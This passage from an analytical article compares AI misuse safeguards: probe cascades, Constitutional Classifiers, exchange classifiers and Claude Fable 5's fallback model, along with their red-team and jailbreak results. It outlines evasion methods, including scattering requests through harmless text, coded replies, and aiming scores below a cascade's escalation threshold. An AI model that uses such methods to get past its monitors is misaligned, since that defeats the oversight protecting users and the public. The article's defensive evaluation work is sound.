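It also overstates one comparison, claiming in the text that a variant of the ten-token probe outperforms all the language models. That variant's weighted test error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the uncertainty ranges are wide, it would be fairer to say that the variant performs about as well at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

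### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a larger model in a cascade. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper threshold. The larger model decides the cases in between. *RISA* also has two thresholds, but it makes no correction when a score falls between them.

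In one comparison, sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. In another, the cascade beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. If every case cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all, so the 8% and 1/50 figures probably describe different settings. The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because most of the error ranges overlap and the researchers identified the best settings from test results.

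A cascade helps with ordinary shift only if unfamiliar prompts get uncertain scores. It would help the plain-average probe little on long attacks, because the harmless code pulls nearly all of them towards the same confident "harmless" score. If 400 of 1,000 disguised attacks scored below the lower threshold, even a perfect larger model would miss those 400, because the cascade would never send them to it. An attacker can aim for scores below that threshold, much as the adapted attack on Bosco and Srinivasan's triggered steering kept the probe from switching the steering on.

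### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system uses guard models trained on synthetic examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for each rule. The researchers then translate, reword and disguise these examples, partly with known jailbreak techniques. When the refusal policy changes, they can edit the rules and generate new labelled data instead of relabelling old prompts.

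One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the main model generates it and can stop generation partway through. The main model's weights stay fixed.

The paper's best-known results come from two versions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

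A revised version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased compute by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts were a fixed set, and the red-teamers had not attacked this version.

The classifiers did worse in a public challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

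### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the old system's weakness to its separate checks on prompts and replies. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get a reply in coded language that meant little without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less useful to the people using them. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

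The new system's "exchange classifier" therefore reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce the cost, a probe on the main model's activations first screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those cases is

*z = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>guard</sub>*.

Unlike rescaling, adding a second score can change how exchanges are ranked. Suppose a harmful exchange has a probe score of 1 and a guard score of 3, and a harmless one has scores of 2 and −1. The probe alone ranks the harmless exchange higher, but the combined scores are 1.90 and 0.65, so the harmful one ranks higher. On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the combination missed fewer attacks than the probe or the guard model alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the guard model were more independent of each other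 than those of two guard models.

The probe averages its scores over nearby tokens for the same reason as Google's. A single freak token shouldn't stop a whole reply.

The table compares four versions. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team attempts | Serious flaws | Live requests refused |
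|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the earlier paper to 0.05%. But their rebuilt version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains a small part of that fall. The two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one. The new design's reduction in compute is far more impressive.

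The robustness gain is promising but uncertain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious flaw they found took 30 hours. At the old system's rate, we would expect about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The target questions and the rewards also changed between tests.

People outside the bounty programme had more success. Experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, but only with substantial effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to UKTN (2025), the time the institute needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours, but every system it tested remained vulnerable.

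### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed how it handles requests flagged by a classifier. If a classifier flagged a request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Anthropic's apps sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback.

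Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, so the operator can set a lower threshold. In the opening example, where a harmful answer was nine times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing was better above a harm probability of 0.1. If a slightly weaker answer is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, and the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help, the system should switch models above a probability of 0.2/9.2, or about 0.02.

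Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cyber safeguard as a probe followed by a trained classifier. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful single requests, and the model complied with none. But UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably complete long tasks.

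The public bug bounty received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal one. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5. They couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

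*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent study, found the same split between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested both models on 7,826 harmful goals, using four families of automated attack. The models blocked nearly all attempts that only disguised the text, and most of the successful attacks were ones that revised their prompts.

### Which additions help?

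Operators can supplement a threshold in several ways, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Ordinary shift | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelled samples | Helps | Helps with attacks already found |
| Drift alarms | Weak evidence | Partial help in laboratory tests |
| Re-fitting | Helps | Helps with attacks already found |
| Checks on replies | Suggestive evidence | Helps |
| Limits on attempts | No evidence of help | Indirect evidence |
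| Account-level review | No evidence of help | Plausible, but unmeasured |

Fresh labels give an operator the best chance of correcting an ordinary shift. Sixteen labels were enough to improve most of the corrections in Afrin and Shihab's tests. Finding missed harmful requests is harder because they are rare. If one answered request in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Checking the cases that a cascade passes to its larger model is more efficient, but it won't reveal attacks that the probe let through with high confidence. Bug bounties can supply examples of those attacks.

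Users can help find false alarms if they know that a safeguard has acted. A researcher who gets a worse answer without being told why can't report a mistake. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. After complaints, the company replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

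A drift alarm needs no labels. For example, an operator could investigate if the share of traffic that the probe escalates jumps from 5.5% to 8%. But a few carefully written attacks would barely change that share. Qian and colleagues' detectors missed many switches to a new attack method, even in streams made up entirely of attacks. With ordinary shift, the novelty detectors Su and colleagues tested missed most unfamiliar images. Google's and Anthropic's papers don't report testing such an alarm on live traffic.

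Anthropic has re-fitted Fable 5's classifiers for both reasons. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. Within about two and a half weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

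The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, and the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic said the original bypass was minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and the requests fell within a "safety margin" of probably harmless tasks that the company blocks as a precaution. The margin makes a small evasion less dangerous, but it also causes false alarms for ordinary programmers.

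The other re-fit was for ordinary users. At launch, the classifiers sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewritten rules and retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, especially for everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests but gave no miss rate. Without one, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from blocking less.

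The clearest evidence of protection against attackers is for checks on replies. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-team prompts against several versions of the system. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the main model's own training, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with a reply classifier as well. These were saved prompts, so an attacker who adapted to the reply classifier might do better. On ordinary traffic, the refusal rate was 0.038% with the exchange classifier and 0.073% with separate checks, though the two systems guarded different models.

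Limits on repeated attempts should help most when successful attacks are hard to find, like the one that took 30 hours, but none of these studies tests the same safeguard with and without a limit. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks". It applies the charge in the categories where false alarms are rarest, but legitimate users still have to pay when it blocks their requests by mistake.

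Account-level review can use evidence that the score for a single request doesn't contain. Suppose a provider reviews any account with ten blocked requests. An attacker whose attempts fail 95% of the time would reach ten after about 11 attempts. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.05% of requests, an ordinary user who sent 1,000 requests would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching ten.

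Repeated flags on one account aren't proof of an attack, because a toxicologist or security analyst may trigger the same false alarm many times. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests, but it hasn't published figures on how many such attacks this catches.
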